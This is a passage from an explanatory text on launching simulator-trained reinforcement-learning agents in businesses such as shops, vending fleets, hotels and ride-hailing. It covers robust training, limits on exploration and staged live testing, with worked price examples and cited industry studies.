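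A small trial budget also limits the chance of detecting a real change. That chance exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most the total budget divided by the minimum cost of a trial. If each trial costs at least 50 and the owner allows 10 at each of two reviews, the difference is at most 20/50, or 40 percentage points. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the owner has at most a 45 percent chance of detecting the change.

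These results depend on assumptions that many businesses don't meet:

- One unit's actions do not affect another's results. This fails if two branches share customers, so that a stock-out at one raises sales at the other.
- The rule linking situations, actions and outcomes stays the same, and only the hidden variable's distribution changes. A new product that alters how sales respond to stock would break this.
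- The simulator was exactly right for the historical period. This excludes model mismatch at launch, such as the shop's wrong slope.
- The distribution changes by no more than a fixed amount in each period, which rules out a sudden shock.

The third assumption is the most restrictive for the businesses in the earlier sections, but the lock-in argument holds without it. An agent that never tries a price keeps its estimate for that price, whether the estimate was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

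### A thousand vending machines

Parikh and colleagues tested the strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each machine holds up to three units, and every day the agent orders zero to three, either from a local supplier with same-day delivery or from a cheaper warehouse that takes two days. Demand at each machine is low, medium or high, but this level is not recorded.

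The simulated changes have half-lives from about two days to about 230. They also differ in how many machines they affect and how much of the change shows up in ordinary sales. Mistakes are cheap in runs where an unsold unit stays fresh for four more days, and expensive in runs where it lasts one more day and costs more to throw away. When mistakes are expensive, the simulator-optimal policy stocks little, because demand before the change averages only about 0.8 units a day. In the corner zone where demand booms, average demand rises from about 0.7 to about 2.4 units a day.

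When mistakes were cheap, collecting data was worth little. The policy that was optimal in the simulator already stocked close to the machines' capacity, and no strategy beat it by more than 4 percent. The table shows the results when mistakes were expensive. In the first two columns of results, demand rises above what the policy stocks, so the rise does not show up directly in ordinary sales.

| Strategy | One zone in nine changes | Eight zones in nine change | Nothing changes |
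|---|---|---|---|
| Passive refitting | +16.0% | +50.9% | +0.7% |
| Exploration that favours uncertain actions | −5.4% | +34.8% | −26.4% |
| Exploration by random draws (Thompson sampling) | −42.4% | +49.7% | −94.7% |
| Bounded experiments | +11.1% | +72.0% | −1.1% |

*(Total profit relative to never refitting, as reported by Parikh and colleagues. The first two columns of results are medians over five speeds of change, and the last is for one speed setting.)*

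When nothing changed, never refitting was the best choice or close to it. Passive refitting gained slightly in that column because the simulator was not quite exact. It ignores the fact that a machine's stock level carries some information about its hidden demand. The gain therefore does not contradict the theorem, which says that no strategy can do better than never refitting when the simulator is exact.

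Passive refitting performed best when few machines changed. It did not estimate the new demand precisely, but every demand mix that fitted the sales data led to the same orders, so an experiment could not improve them. Two of the experiment's three tests were also in zones that the change had not reached.

When most machines changed, the experiments did best overall. They beat passive refitting by 21 percent when half of the change took about 23 days and by 10 percent when it took about 70 days, but by no more than 5 percent at other speeds of change. Thompson sampling did best at the two slowest speeds. Across all 25 simulated scenarios with widespread change, including those where ordinary sales revealed part of it, the experiments did best in 16 and Thompson sampling in 8, though some of these leads were too small to matter.

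Continuous exploration was dangerous when the market might not have changed, because the agent kept giving up profit to gather information it didn't need. In a test with 27 machines, the researchers gave each strategy a starting balance of 30 days' profit, charged a daily fee equal to 90 percent of normal profit, and declared it bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative balance. When few machines changed, exploration that favoured uncertain actions went bankrupt in 86 percent of runs and Thompson sampling in 41 percent, compared with 12 percent for experiments and 7 percent for passive refitting. When change was widespread, the rates were between 20 and 26 percent, too close together to rank the strategies.

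The experiments' lead over passive refitting was 25 percent after a single lasting change in demand. The lead fell to 2 percent when demand switched between old and new conditions every 256 days, and disappeared when it switched every 128 days. It was also small, between 0.8 and 4.5 percent, in a check on 27 machines with random sales. Passive refitting got stuck on a poor policy when the calculation used average sales but escaped when sales were random, probably because unusually high or low sales sometimes led it to try a different order.

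The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to test than for choosing the test. In the runs with widespread change, tests that Parikh and colleagues picked at random produced a gain of 72.8 percent, about the same as the 72.0 percent from the tests the simulator ranked highest. When nothing had changed, using the simulator prevented about half of the spending that random selection would have approved. This advantage appeared with 999 machines but not with 27.

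Borrowing data from similar units can also make refitting worse. Passive refitting used sales from neighbouring zones at half weight. When only one zone changed, the neighbours' unchanged sales made the change harder to detect, which cut the gain from refitting roughly in half for most speeds of change. When demand fell slowly in one zone, the fall partly carried over into the neighbours' models, and refitting did slightly worse than leaving the policy alone. A chain that pools its branches' data could have the same problem after a local change.

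The comparison somewhat favours experiments. Parikh and colleagues chose some of their settings using nine of the 25 scenarios in each group but reported results on all 25, while each exploration method ran with one setting. Passive refitting and experiments were also given the exact sales response at each level of demand and had to estimate only the mix. A real business would have to estimate those responses too, and errors would have the same effect as the shop's wrong slope. The ranking of strategies is therefore better supported than the size of the gains, and both come from one invented fleet.

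### A bounded experiment in the shop

The shop's recalibration loop shows why such a test can be worthwhile even when every forecast looks right. At a price of 26.67, the simulator predicts a daily profit of 556, which is what the shop earns. At a price of 22, it predicts 512, so a ten-day test there has a simulated cost of about 440. The test goes ahead if the owner is prepared to lose that much.

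The simulator predicts about 43 sales a day during the test, but the shop sells 52 and earns 624 a day. Over the ten days, it earns about 680 more than it would have at the old price. The gap of nine units a day is more than three times its standard error of about 2.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The owner can now refit the slope as well as the intercept, and the agent moves the price to 22.50, where the shop earns 625 a day. If the slope had been 2, the shop would have lost the 440 and the owner would have learned that the old price was right.

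## Training a policy to tolerate simulator error

In the bounded experiment, the shop's owner corrected a wrong slope after launch. An owner who suspects the error before launch can train the agent to allow for it. Suppose customers buy 60 − slope × (price − 20) units a day, and the owner thinks slopes of 2 and 4 are equally likely. A price of 30, the best for a slope of 2, earns 800 a day if the slope is 2 and 400 if it is 4. The average is 600, the same as the shop already earns at its old price of 20.

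### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of the simulator:

1. List the uncertain parameters and choose a range or probability distribution for each.
2. At the start of each simulated run, draw a value for every parameter.
3. Let the agent act in that version of the simulator and update its policy from the rewards.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average reward stops rising.

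The result is approximately the policy with the highest average reward over all the draws. In the shop, that policy sets a price of 25, which earns 750 when the slope is 2 and 600 when it is 4. Randomising also weakens the optimiser's curse, because a policy can no longer score well by exploiting one simulator's errors.

The shop's profit falls in a straight line as the slope rises, so a single simulator with a slope of 3 would also have led to a price of 25. Randomisation achieves more when the policy can remember earlier results and adapt to them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats the real environment as one of a known set of simulators, but the agent doesn't know which one. In that setting, the best policy generally depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

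For example, the shop's agent could charge 25 for ten days and count sales. It should sell about 50 units a day if the slope is 2 and 40 if it is 4. With a standard deviation of 8 units a day, the ten-day average identifies the right slope about 98 percent of the time. The agent then raises the price to 30 if the slope appears to be 2, or lowers it to 22.50 if it appears to be 4. If it has identified the slope correctly, it earns more over 100 days than it would at a constant price of 25: 79,500 instead of 75,000 with a slope of 2, and 62,250 instead of 60,000 with a slope of 4. Nobody has to retrain it, because it learned in simulation how to respond to either result.

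Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that the loss from using such a policy instead of the best one for the real environment grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of decisions. If the number of decisions rises from 100 to 10,000, the limit on the average loss per decision falls to about a tenth. The theorem requires that the real environment is in the set and that the agent can get from any situation to any other in a limited average time. Without the second condition, which fails in a business whose mistakes drive customers away for good, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

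### Training for the worst case

An owner who cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than about the average can train the agent to maximise the worst result in the range. At any price above 20, the shop earns less with a slope of 4 than with a slope of 2, so the agent charges 22.50, the best price for a slope of 4. The shop then earns 625 if the slope is 4 and 687.50 if it is 2.

When decisions affect later ones, worst-case training changes the value update. Rawat describes a robust version of Q-learning that uses the lowest expected value the next state could have under a set of possible transition probabilities:

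target = reward + γ × min over p of Σ p(next state) × value(next state)

The set usually contains every distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulator's. Multiplying each of the simulator's probabilities by exp(−γ × value / θ) and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the worst distribution in the set, which makes low-value states more likely. A smaller θ makes the agent more cautious.

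Suppose the simulator gives a 90 percent chance of a stocked shelf tomorrow, worth 100, and a 10 percent chance of an empty one, worth 50. With θ = 50 and γ close to 1, the chance of an empty shelf rises to 23 percent, and the expected value falls from 95 to about 88. The agent will therefore order more than it would if it trusted the simulator.

To keep the calculation manageable, the method normally assumes that the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. A real shop has the same slope every day, so the agent may prepare for combinations of errors that cannot occur together.

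The owner can also use distributionally robust training, which falls between training for the average and training for the worst case. The owner gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. If the chance of a slope of 4 is between 30 and 70 percent, the agent assumes 70 percent, the least favorable value, and charges 23.82.

Rawat tested robust training on a simulated household that decides how much of an uncertain income to save. In normal conditions, the robust policy scored only about 0.1 percent worse than the ordinary one. When Rawat raised the chance of the lowest income from 5 to 30 percent, the robust policy did better than the ordinary one, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap to a policy that knew the new probabilities. Its training covered small changes in income, and this change was large.

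A policy can break a fixed limit even if its average is high and the simulator error is small. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example where a policy trained with domain randomisation breaks a safety limit in the real environment, however close every simulator is to reality. For instance, if a warehouse may overflow on at most 5 percent of days, an ordering rule could lead to overflows on 4.9 percent of days in every simulator but 5.1 percent in reality.

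Leaving a margin for uncertainty reduces this risk. Rawat describes a cooling controller for commercial buildings that uses several neural networks to predict quantities such as temperature. The controller considers only actions for which the average prediction, plus a margin that grows with the networks' disagreement, stays within the limit. In live tests of about three months at two sites, it used 9 and 13 percent less energy than the existing controllers and kept to the comfort limits about as well.

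### When the real market lies outside the range

Domain randomisation relies on the live system lying within the chosen range, as Muratore and colleagues warned. The last column below shows what each choice earns if the shop's true slope is 8.

| Choice | Price | Slope 2 | Slope 4 | Slope 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a slope of 2 | 30 | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 25 | 750 | 600 | 300 |
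| Distributionally robust | 23.82 | 724 | 618 | 407 |
| Worst case | 22.50 | 687.50 | 625 | 500 |
| Old price | 20 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

All of the agent's prices earn less than the old price. The objection to these methods is that they protect the business only against errors somebody thought to include, and the most damaging errors are often ones nobody expected.

Imperfect protection is still better than none. With a slope of 8, the worst-case price reduces profit by 100 a day compared with the old price, while the simulator-optimal price reduces it by 600. The adaptive agent would also limit the loss. At a price of 25 it would sell 20 units a day, assume a slope of 4 because that is the closer of the two slopes it knows, and move to 22.50. These smaller losses are a good reason to prefer robust training to ordinary training, but they don't justify launching either policy.

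The owner could widen the range of slopes, but this makes the agent more cautious. If slopes of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, domain randomisation leads to a price of 21.43. If the slope is 2, that price earns 653, almost 100 less than a price of 25 would. Worst-case training leads the agent to keep the old price of 20, because a higher price would reduce profit at a slope of 8 and a lower one would reduce it at a slope of 2.

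Training can also fail if the range is too wide. Da and colleagues describe a remedy from robotics called automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy improves. This stabilises training, but a person still has to decide which parameters to vary.

There is no standard width for the randomisation range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five degrees of randomisation on simulated control tasks, testing each policy without further training in both near-normal and shifted conditions. All three learning algorithms tested could benefit from randomisation, but how much depended on the task, the algorithm, the width of the range and the size of the shift.

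Fitting the range to real data answers the objection better. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends calibrating the simulator first and then randomising only what remains uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a version that finds the distribution of parameters under which the real records are most likely. The paper proves that this distribution converges to the true parameters as records accumulate, assuming that the real system belongs to the family of simulators and that different sets of parameters can be distinguished from the records.

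The shop's old records fail the second condition because every slope predicts 60 sales at a price of 20. Charging 22 for ten days would supply the missing information. If the slope is 8, the shop would sell about 44 units a day, and the estimated slope would be about 8, with a standard error of about 1.3. The trial would cost 720 in total lost profit, while charging 25 would lose 300 every day.

However, fitting cannot reveal a mechanism that the simulator lacks, such as the rival who takes customers only at prices above 25. More data from lower prices would only narrow the range of slopes around 2.

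### Limits on distance from past behaviour

The owner can also restrict what the agent does instead of listing what might be wrong with the simulator. If the price must stay within 10 percent of 20, the agent charges 22 and earns 672 a day with a slope of 2, 624 with a slope of 4 and 528 with a slope of 8. The limit works because the old price is known to be acceptable and small changes have small effects. If the slope really is 2, the limit reduces earnings by 128 a day.

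Shi and colleagues used a softer limit in Virtual Taobao, on the size of the new search policy's actions. Each action is a list of numbers that determines how the search engine ranks products, and most of the recorded ones were small in total size. Shi and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for large actions:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(size of action − μ, 0))

An action's size is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The penalty starts when the size exceeds μ, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. Shi and colleagues set μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so an action of size 0.51 earns two thirds of its normal reward.

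The shop could base the penalty on the distance from the old price instead of the size of the action. Suppose the penalty starts when the price is 2 away from the old one, and the simulator assumes a slope of 2. With ρ = 0.1, the agent charges 22, because at 30 its adjusted profit would be only 444. With ρ = 0.01, the penalty is too weak to offset the extra simulated profit, and the agent charges 28. The owner has to choose ρ without knowing how wrong the simulator is.

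Shi and colleagues trained the same algorithm in Virtual Taobao with and without the penalty, then compared the two policies on the real site. The penalised policy always had higher sales, both in value and in number of items, which is direct evidence that the unpenalised policy had been exploiting errors in the simulator. In separate live comparisons with two conventional supervised methods, customers bought something from 10.1 percent of the penalised policy's result pages, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for those methods. The penalty uses the size of an action as a stand-in for its distance from past behaviour, which is reasonable only because most past actions were small.

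Rawat reports that the agent in Meta's advertising system adjusts only a couple of dozen numbers in the existing bidding formula, and that training penalises bids far from those the formula already makes. In Meta's campaign simulator, results swung abruptly when the penalty was weak or absent, and the gain almost disappeared when the penalty was ten times the chosen strength. At the chosen strength, the agent gained more than 0.5 percent over the existing formula in the simulator and about 0.17 percent live. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the restrictions probably didn't remove the whole sim-to-real gap.

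### Ordering rules from inventory theory

In inventory, decades of theory suggest what a sensible policy looks like. The best-known rule is the base-stock policy, which orders enough to bring the total stock, including goods on the way, up to a target. Xie and colleagues built this into Alibaba's agent, so the neural network chooses the target instead of the order:

order = max(target − total stock, 0)

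One rule orders enough to bring stock up to a target, so if the target is 300 units and the company has 220 in stock or on the way, it orders 80. A second rule calculates the order as a weighted sum of recent and forecast demand plus a constant, and the network chooses the weights. Alibaba combines the two rules by using the weighted sum as the target.

Xie and colleagues trained agents on records from July to September 2024 and tested them on 5,000 products from February to April 2025. For the learning algorithm that Alibaba later deployed, removing these two rules raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and kept stock in the warehouse 6.1 days longer. Alibaba treats one percentage point of stock-outs as equal to two days of stock, so the total difference is equivalent to about 13 points. The rules mattered much less for the training method that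 Madeka and colleagues used at Amazon, which the base-stock rule improved by about 0.7 points.

Part of the 13-point difference probably comes from limited tuning, since each version had ten training attempts of about a day each. Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to undo the rules, so the rules make sensible orders easier to learn but don't rule out bad ones the way a price cap rules out bad prices.

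The live results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of the rules, because no live test compared agents with and without them. In a July 2024 pilot, Alibaba gave the agent 10 percent of its imported products. Relative to the other imported products, stock-outs fell by 0.83 percentage points and holding time fell by 9.5 days. However, Alibaba had picked products with unusually poor inventory results, which might have improved anyway. After the wider launch in April 2025, holding time fell by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in stock-outs. Alibaba estimated the launch figures by simulating what the old system would have done in the same month.

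*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, an Amazon study by Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), uses theory to guide training. As Xie and colleagues describe it, training penalizes the policy for violating a property that theorists have proved for optimal policies, typically that a company should order less when it already has more stock. In an example with realistic demand, the added structure made the policy more robust on data it had not seen, but the study reports no live test.

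### Giving the agent one number to choose

A business can also let the agent choose a single number and leave the remaining decisions to a conventional program, as the hotel pilot in Shanghai did. Each hotel sold rooms through several channels, such as direct booking, membership and travel websites, each with its own discount. Chen, Xu and colleagues had the agent choose only the average discount (*A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, 2023).

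The hotel divided the 90 days before each night's stay into ten periods. For each period and each level of average revenue per room so far, the agent kept a running average of the revenue that had followed each discount. A linear program, a standard method for dividing limited resources, then allocated the remaining rooms. Rawat gives the problem it solved:

maximise Σ wₖxₖ subject to Σ xₖ = C and Σ δₖxₖ ≤ aC

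Here xₖ is the number of rooms for channel k, δₖ is that channel's discount, C is the number of rooms left, and a is the agent's average discount. The weights wₖ represent the hotel's preferences among channels.

Suppose a hotel has 40 rooms left at a base rate of 300. Direct bookings get 10 percent off, travel websites get 30 percent off, and the hotel prefers the websites because they reach more people. If the agent chooses an average discount of 20 percent, the program gives 20 rooms to each channel, and the average price is 240. If the agent wrongly chooses 30 percent, all 40 rooms go to the websites at 210. The mistake is expensive, but the agent cannot sell rooms at 90 percent off or close a channel for reasons no manager understands.

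The pilot's 11.8 percent gain in revenue per available room is an average across the five hotels. The researchers compared each hotel with a synthetic control, a weighted mix drawn from 271 other hotels in the city and chosen to match it before the pilot. If the pilot had no real effect, the chance of a result this large was about 0.9 percent. The estimated increases in room rates and occupancy, 5.9 and 5.2 percent, were too uncertain to show which caused the gain.

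*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) reports another live pricing pilot with a restricted policy. The policy was a decision tree, a short series of questions that leads to a price, so managers could read the whole rule. Over 17 weeks, revenue averaged 6.9 percent more than in a synthetic control.

In both pilots, a policy simple enough for managers to check earned more than existing practice. The pilots are weaker evidence about simulator error, because the hotels' agent learned from real bookings and the decision trees came from past records. Neither pilot included an unrestricted agent, so how much the restrictions reduced earnings is unknown. The narrower the agent's choice, the more its results depend on the program around it. For example, if a hotel's channel weights are wrong, the agent cannot correct them by changing the average discount.

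## Testing a policy before and during launch

Robust training and narrow limits reduce the damage an inaccurate simulator can cause, but they don't show whether the finished policy beats the old one. Companies usually test this in stages that put more and more of the business at risk. They compare the simulator with past results, stress-test the policy in the simulator, let it recommend actions without taking them, let it control a small share of the live system, run a full A/B test, and finally launch it everywhere.

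In the shop whose real demand slope is 4 instead of 2, a price of 30 earns 400 a day, 200 less than the old price earned. The owner would not discover this until the agent set a real price.

### Checking the simulator against the old policy

A fidelity check runs a policy in the simulator and compares the results with what the same policy did in the live system. Normally only the old policy has live results.

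*ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at DiDi, where a system decides whether to offer a passenger's order to a particular driver at once or hold it briefly in case a better match appears. The team ran the existing policy in DiDi's matching simulator and compared its decisions with its live decisions over seven days. Across combinations of city and hour, the simulated and real hold rates had a correlation of 0.94. The policy sorts orders into levels from immediate release to the longest hold, and the simulated and real shares of orders in each level differed by 0.46 percentage points on average.

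Simulated rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent correlate perfectly with real rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent, so a high correlation doesn't rule out an error in scale. The close match in shares does rule out such an error at DiDi. But the policy itself decides which orders to hold, so it will hold similar orders in both places as long as the simulator supplies realistic orders and drivers. The match therefore doesn't show whether the simulator correctly predicts how passengers react to the wait. Zhang and colleagues add that the mix of outcomes among held orders was also consistent, but they give no figure.

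The shop's simulator would pass such a check, because it predicts 60 sales at the old price and the shop sells 60. A simulator's accuracy under the old policy therefore supports a new policy only to the extent that the two policies act alike. DiDi's old and new policies did act alike. The new one changed the overall hold rate by only 0.04 percent, and the largest shift among the groups of orders compared was 0.28 percentage points.

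The check could still miss failures. The team also tested reduced versions of the new policy on live traffic, all trained with the same simulator. The full version raised drivers' income by 0.64 percent, but two reduced versions lowered it, by 0.26 and 0.37 percent. These versions differed in how the team trained the reward and which simulated outcomes the agent learned from, and comparing hold rates cannot detect errors in either. The study gives no error margins for the reduced versions, so the two losses may be partly chance.

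A more demanding check is to have the simulator predict the effect of a policy change that has already happened, as Amazon did when it replayed its first ordering trial. Accuracy also depends on which quantity is predicted. Amazon's simulator predicted total deliveries far better than orders for single products.

A business with no past change to predict can build an artificial market in which it knows the right answer. The fashion retailer Zalando did this for a system that forecasts demand and then picks discounts with an optimiser. The system isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, but it raises the same testing problem. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) compares two forecasting models that differed only in the formula for penalising errors during training. The models' forecasts were almost equally accurate. The team then let the optimiser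 choose discounts with each model and compared the results with those of an optimiser that knew the true demand.

| Model | Promised profit | Delivered profit | Promised revenue | Delivered revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error penalty | 115% | 93% | 107% | 89% |
| Tweedie penalty, suited to many zeros | 94% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

*(Profit contribution and net merchandise value, as percentages of what perfect knowledge of demand earns.)*

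The first model predicted higher earnings than even perfect knowledge could achieve, another case of the optimizer's curse. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed this. Both models led to almost the same long-term profit, the optimizer's objective, so the choice of model mattered more for the forecast than for the discounts.

### Stress tests

A stress test deliberately changes the simulator and measures how the policy performs. The obvious change is to scale demand up and down. If the shop's owner halves simulated demand, a price of 30 earns 400 a day and the old price earns 300. At one and a half times normal demand, they earn 1,200 and 900. The price of 30 earns a third more each time because multiplying demand by a constant doesn't change the best price, so the test would pass a policy that loses 200 a day in the real shop.

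Scaling demand is more informative for a hotel, which can run out of rooms. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, Shen and Jaillet (2026) simulated a 26-room hotel whose guests may cancel or change their bookings up to 14 days later. One agent waits for these outcomes before learning from a booking. The other learns immediately, using outcomes predicted by a logit model fitted to 61,619 real bookings. Both were trained under normal demand and then tested at five demand levels.

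| Demand | Agent that waits | Agent that predicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of normal | −1,803 | −1,598 | +11.4% |
| 85% | 6,029 | 6,780 | +12.4% |
| 100% | 11,502 | 11,387 | −1.0% |
| 115% | 13,415 | 12,894 | −3.9% |
| 150% | 24,649 | 26,547 | +7.7% |

*(Average simulated reward in dollars over 54 runs, as reported by Shen and Jaillet.)*

In the test, both agents lost money when demand halved, and neither was better at every demand level. The predicting agent's shortfall at 115 percent could be due to chance, since it was one of ten comparisons in the study and was not significant after correcting for that number.

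Other tests changed the form of the simulator's equations. In three of them, customers no longer followed the logit model. For example, some guests treated similar rooms as close substitutes, or business and leisure travellers had different price sensitivities. The predicting agent did worse than the waiting one in all three, by 1.4 to 2.6 percent. In another test, the simulated guests disliked prices far from the average. Shen and Jaillet call this effect mild, but it cuts the weight of a room priced 100 dollars from the average by 39 percent in the formula. This change in the shape of demand did far more damage than a 15 percent change in its level. The waiting agent's reward fell from 10,330 to 402, and the predicting agent's from 10,657 to −36.

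Shen and Jaillet state that none of this validates the agents on real deployment data. Every agent trained and acted in a simulator, and the researchers chose each change, so they could measure exactly how the agents responded but not whether real guests would change in that way. A stress test can reject a policy that fails under plausible conditions, but like domain randomisation, it covers only the conditions somebody thought of.

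### Screening against preset guardrails

Before a policy touches customers, a company can compare its predicted results with guardrails that it fixed in advance, so that a large gain on one measure doesn't excuse harm on another. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, did this for floors, the minimum prices at which publishers sell advertising slots. They replayed 53 million logged auction opportunities under 18 simple rules for raising floors. A rule passed if it met all of these conditions:

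- revenue per opportunity rose by at least 0.5 percent, and rose on every day
- the publisher still sold at least 98 percent of the slots it had sold before, overall and on the worst day
- advertisers kept at least 97 percent of their clicks and 90 percent of their conversions, such as purchases
- a combined score, which counts a conversion as ten clicks, stayed at 97 percent or more

Sixteen of the 18 rules passed. The other two failed because their gains of about 0.2 percent were too small, so the guardrails rejected no rule for doing harm. Even a rule that raised every floor by 30 percent passed. Guardrails calculated by replay rely on its assumption that advertisers bid as before.

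The best rule raised a floor only when the recorded bid exceeded it by at least 100 units. Suppose an advertiser bid 200 against a floor of 20 and paid 60. If the new floor is 80, the slot still sells and the publisher collects 80. This rule raised replayed revenue by 47.7 percent, and by 43.9 percent when Shekhar and Howard applied it unchanged to a later nine-day period. Advertisers' reactions would have to reduce the new revenue by 32.3 percent to cancel the 47.7 percent gain (1 − 1/1.477 = 0.323).

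Five simpler procedures, such as choosing by replay alone or by replay with guardrails, picked the same rule and would have launched it directly. Shekhar and Howard instead recommend a live test, because logs contain no reactions to the new floors. This is sound advice, but it follows from the design of their procedure, which permits a launch only after live evidence, however good the logged results are. They ran no live test, so nobody knows what the rule would have earned.

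### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and recommends an action, but the old policy still acts. Shekhar and Howard propose doing this for 7 to 14 days to test the recording system and find out how much of the data a later evaluation can use. For each auction, the system would record the current floor, the floor the agent would have set, the bid, whether the slot would still have sold, and the probability with which a later experiment would assign each option.

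Shadow running is good at finding observation and action gaps, such as a missing data field, a recommendation that arrives too late, or an order for 37 units from a supplier that ships cases of 24. It can also show how often the agent disagrees with the old policy, but it cannot measure the effects of actions nobody takes. If the shop's agent recommended a price of 30 every morning while the shop kept charging 20 and selling 60 units, the owner would learn nothing about sales at 30.

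When decisions have lasting effects, the recommendations in a shadow log can be misleading. Suppose an ordering agent has a target of 300 units of total stock. Stock is at 220, so it recommends ordering 80. The old policy orders nothing, the shop sells 40 units, and the next day the agent recommends 120 because stock is down to 180. The shadow log adds up to 200 units, but the agent would have ordered only 120 if it had been in control, 80 on the first day and 40 on the second. The log overstates its orders because the second recommendation includes the 80 units that were never ordered.

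### A small live share

A small live share is the first stage that can expose the shop's mistake. How much it reveals depends on how many units (customers, products or days) the agent controls. The usual formula for two equal groups is

units per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

If outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 percent of their average, detecting a 2 percent gain takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 / 2)² = 9,800 units per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Detecting a 1 percent gain takes four times as many units.

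When the comparison group is very large, the agent's group can be half the size it would need in an even split, about 4,900 units. A company that gives the agent only 1 percent of its customers would still need 490,000 customers in total. With 500 customers in the agent's group, the company could reliably detect only a change of more than 6 percent, which is enough to reveal a disastrous loss but not to confirm a typical gain.

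The shop gets only one observation per day. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 8 units at either price, the owner needs about seven days at each price to detect the loss of 200 a day. Detecting a gain of 2 percent, or 12 a day, would take roughly 700 days at each price, even if the margin stayed at 10.

### Limits on live exploration

An agent that tries new actions on customers can follow a rule that limits its total loss. The conservative-bandit rule requires that, after every decision t,

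total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × baseline reward

where α is the share of the baseline's earnings that the business is willing to give up. Before trying a new action, the agent assumes a pessimistic result and checks whether the total would stay above the limit. If not, it uses the baseline policy.

Suppose the shop sets α at 5 percent, which allows an average loss of 30 a day. The agent has no data on a price of 30, so it assumes a profit of zero. After 19 days at the old price it has earned 11,400, exactly 95 percent of what the old price earns in 20 days, so it can try a price of 30 on day 20. The shop earns 400 that day, not zero, so the agent can try again on day 27. Collecting the seven days of data that the owner needs takes about two months and costs 1,400 in lost profit, the same as trying the price for seven days in a row.

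The rule also assumes that each day's reward shows the full effect of that day's action. If customers who paid 30 stay away the following week, the agent records the loss on days when it charged the old price. The business has to know what the baseline policy would have earned, too, which is hard when demand is changing.

Alibaba's bidding team, whose simulator had failed to rank ten policies correctly, limited each bid in advance instead. Mou and colleagues let the agent explore only within a distance ξ of the bid that the existing policy would make, and only for a limited number of consecutive time steps. The existing policy bids the rest of the time. The distance must satisfy

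ξ ≤ ε / (L × γ^t₁ × ΔT)

Here ε is the largest acceptable loss in total value, ΔT is the number of exploring steps, t₁ is the step at which exploring starts, and γ is the discount factor. L is the most that total value can change when one bid changes by one unit. Changing one bid by ξ lowers total value by at most L × ξ, so ΔT such changes lower it by at most L × ξ × ΔT, with later losses discounted. If an advertiser normally wins a total value of 1,000, a 5 percent loss limit sets ε to 50. With L = 20 and five exploring steps starting at step 0, the agent may move each bid by up to 50/(20 × 5) = 0.5.

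Within this range, the agent picks bids at random, but is more likely to pick bids close to the existing one and bids that the policy in training rates highly. In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, this lowered the value they won by 1.83 percent, compared with 3.32 percent for random bids that ignored the ratings. Both losses were below the 5 percent limit. In a simulated market, the loss was at most 3.52 percent, even when the ratings came from a bad policy.

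The guarantee depends on L, whose formula assumes limits on the value and price of a slot, on how many more slots a higher bid can win, and on how much future value depends on the remaining budget. If a slightly higher bid wins many more slots than assumed, the loss can exceed ε. The live figures are totals, so some advertisers may have lost more than 5 percent. Testing a narrow range of actions also provides little information about actions far outside it, as the shop's price tests at 19 and 21 showed.

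### Interference and switchback tests

An A/B test gives a fair comparison only if one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's result. When it does, the effect is called interference. Suppose twenty passengers want rides and ten drivers are free, with half the passengers under a new matching policy and half under the old one. If the new policy gets seven of the drivers, its passengers get seven trips and the others get three. The new policy appears to more than double the number of trips, but the ten drivers would make ten trips under either policy.

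A switchback test avoids the competition by applying one policy at a time to a whole market and switching between policies. DiDi tested its new hold policy this way, in half-hour periods over 28 days in five Brazilian cities with about 100,000 requests a day. Compared with the old policy, the new one raised the share of requests that ended in a completed trip by 0.57 percent, and passengers made 2.07 percent fewer cancellations after a driver had accepted. Trips and drivers' income rose in all five cities.

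However, each slice affects the next. If the new policy leaves drivers in better places at 10:00, the old policy benefits at 10:05. Longer slices reduce this carryover but provide fewer comparisons. Four weeks contain 1,344 half-hour slices but only 336 two-hour ones.

Carryover is a particular problem in inventory. Suppose a shop sells 60 units every day at 20 and buys them at 10. Under the old rule it stocks up to 60 units each morning, and under the new one it stocks up to 80. If the shop starts with no stock and uses the new rule, it buys 80 units and has 20 left over, so it earns 1,200 − 800 = 400. The next day, under the old rule, it needs to buy only 40 units and earns 800. In a test that alternates between the rules, the new one therefore appears to earn 400 a day less than the old one. Used continuously, either rule would earn 600 a day after the first morning. In this example, the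 error disappears if the shop counts each unit's cost on the day the unit sells.

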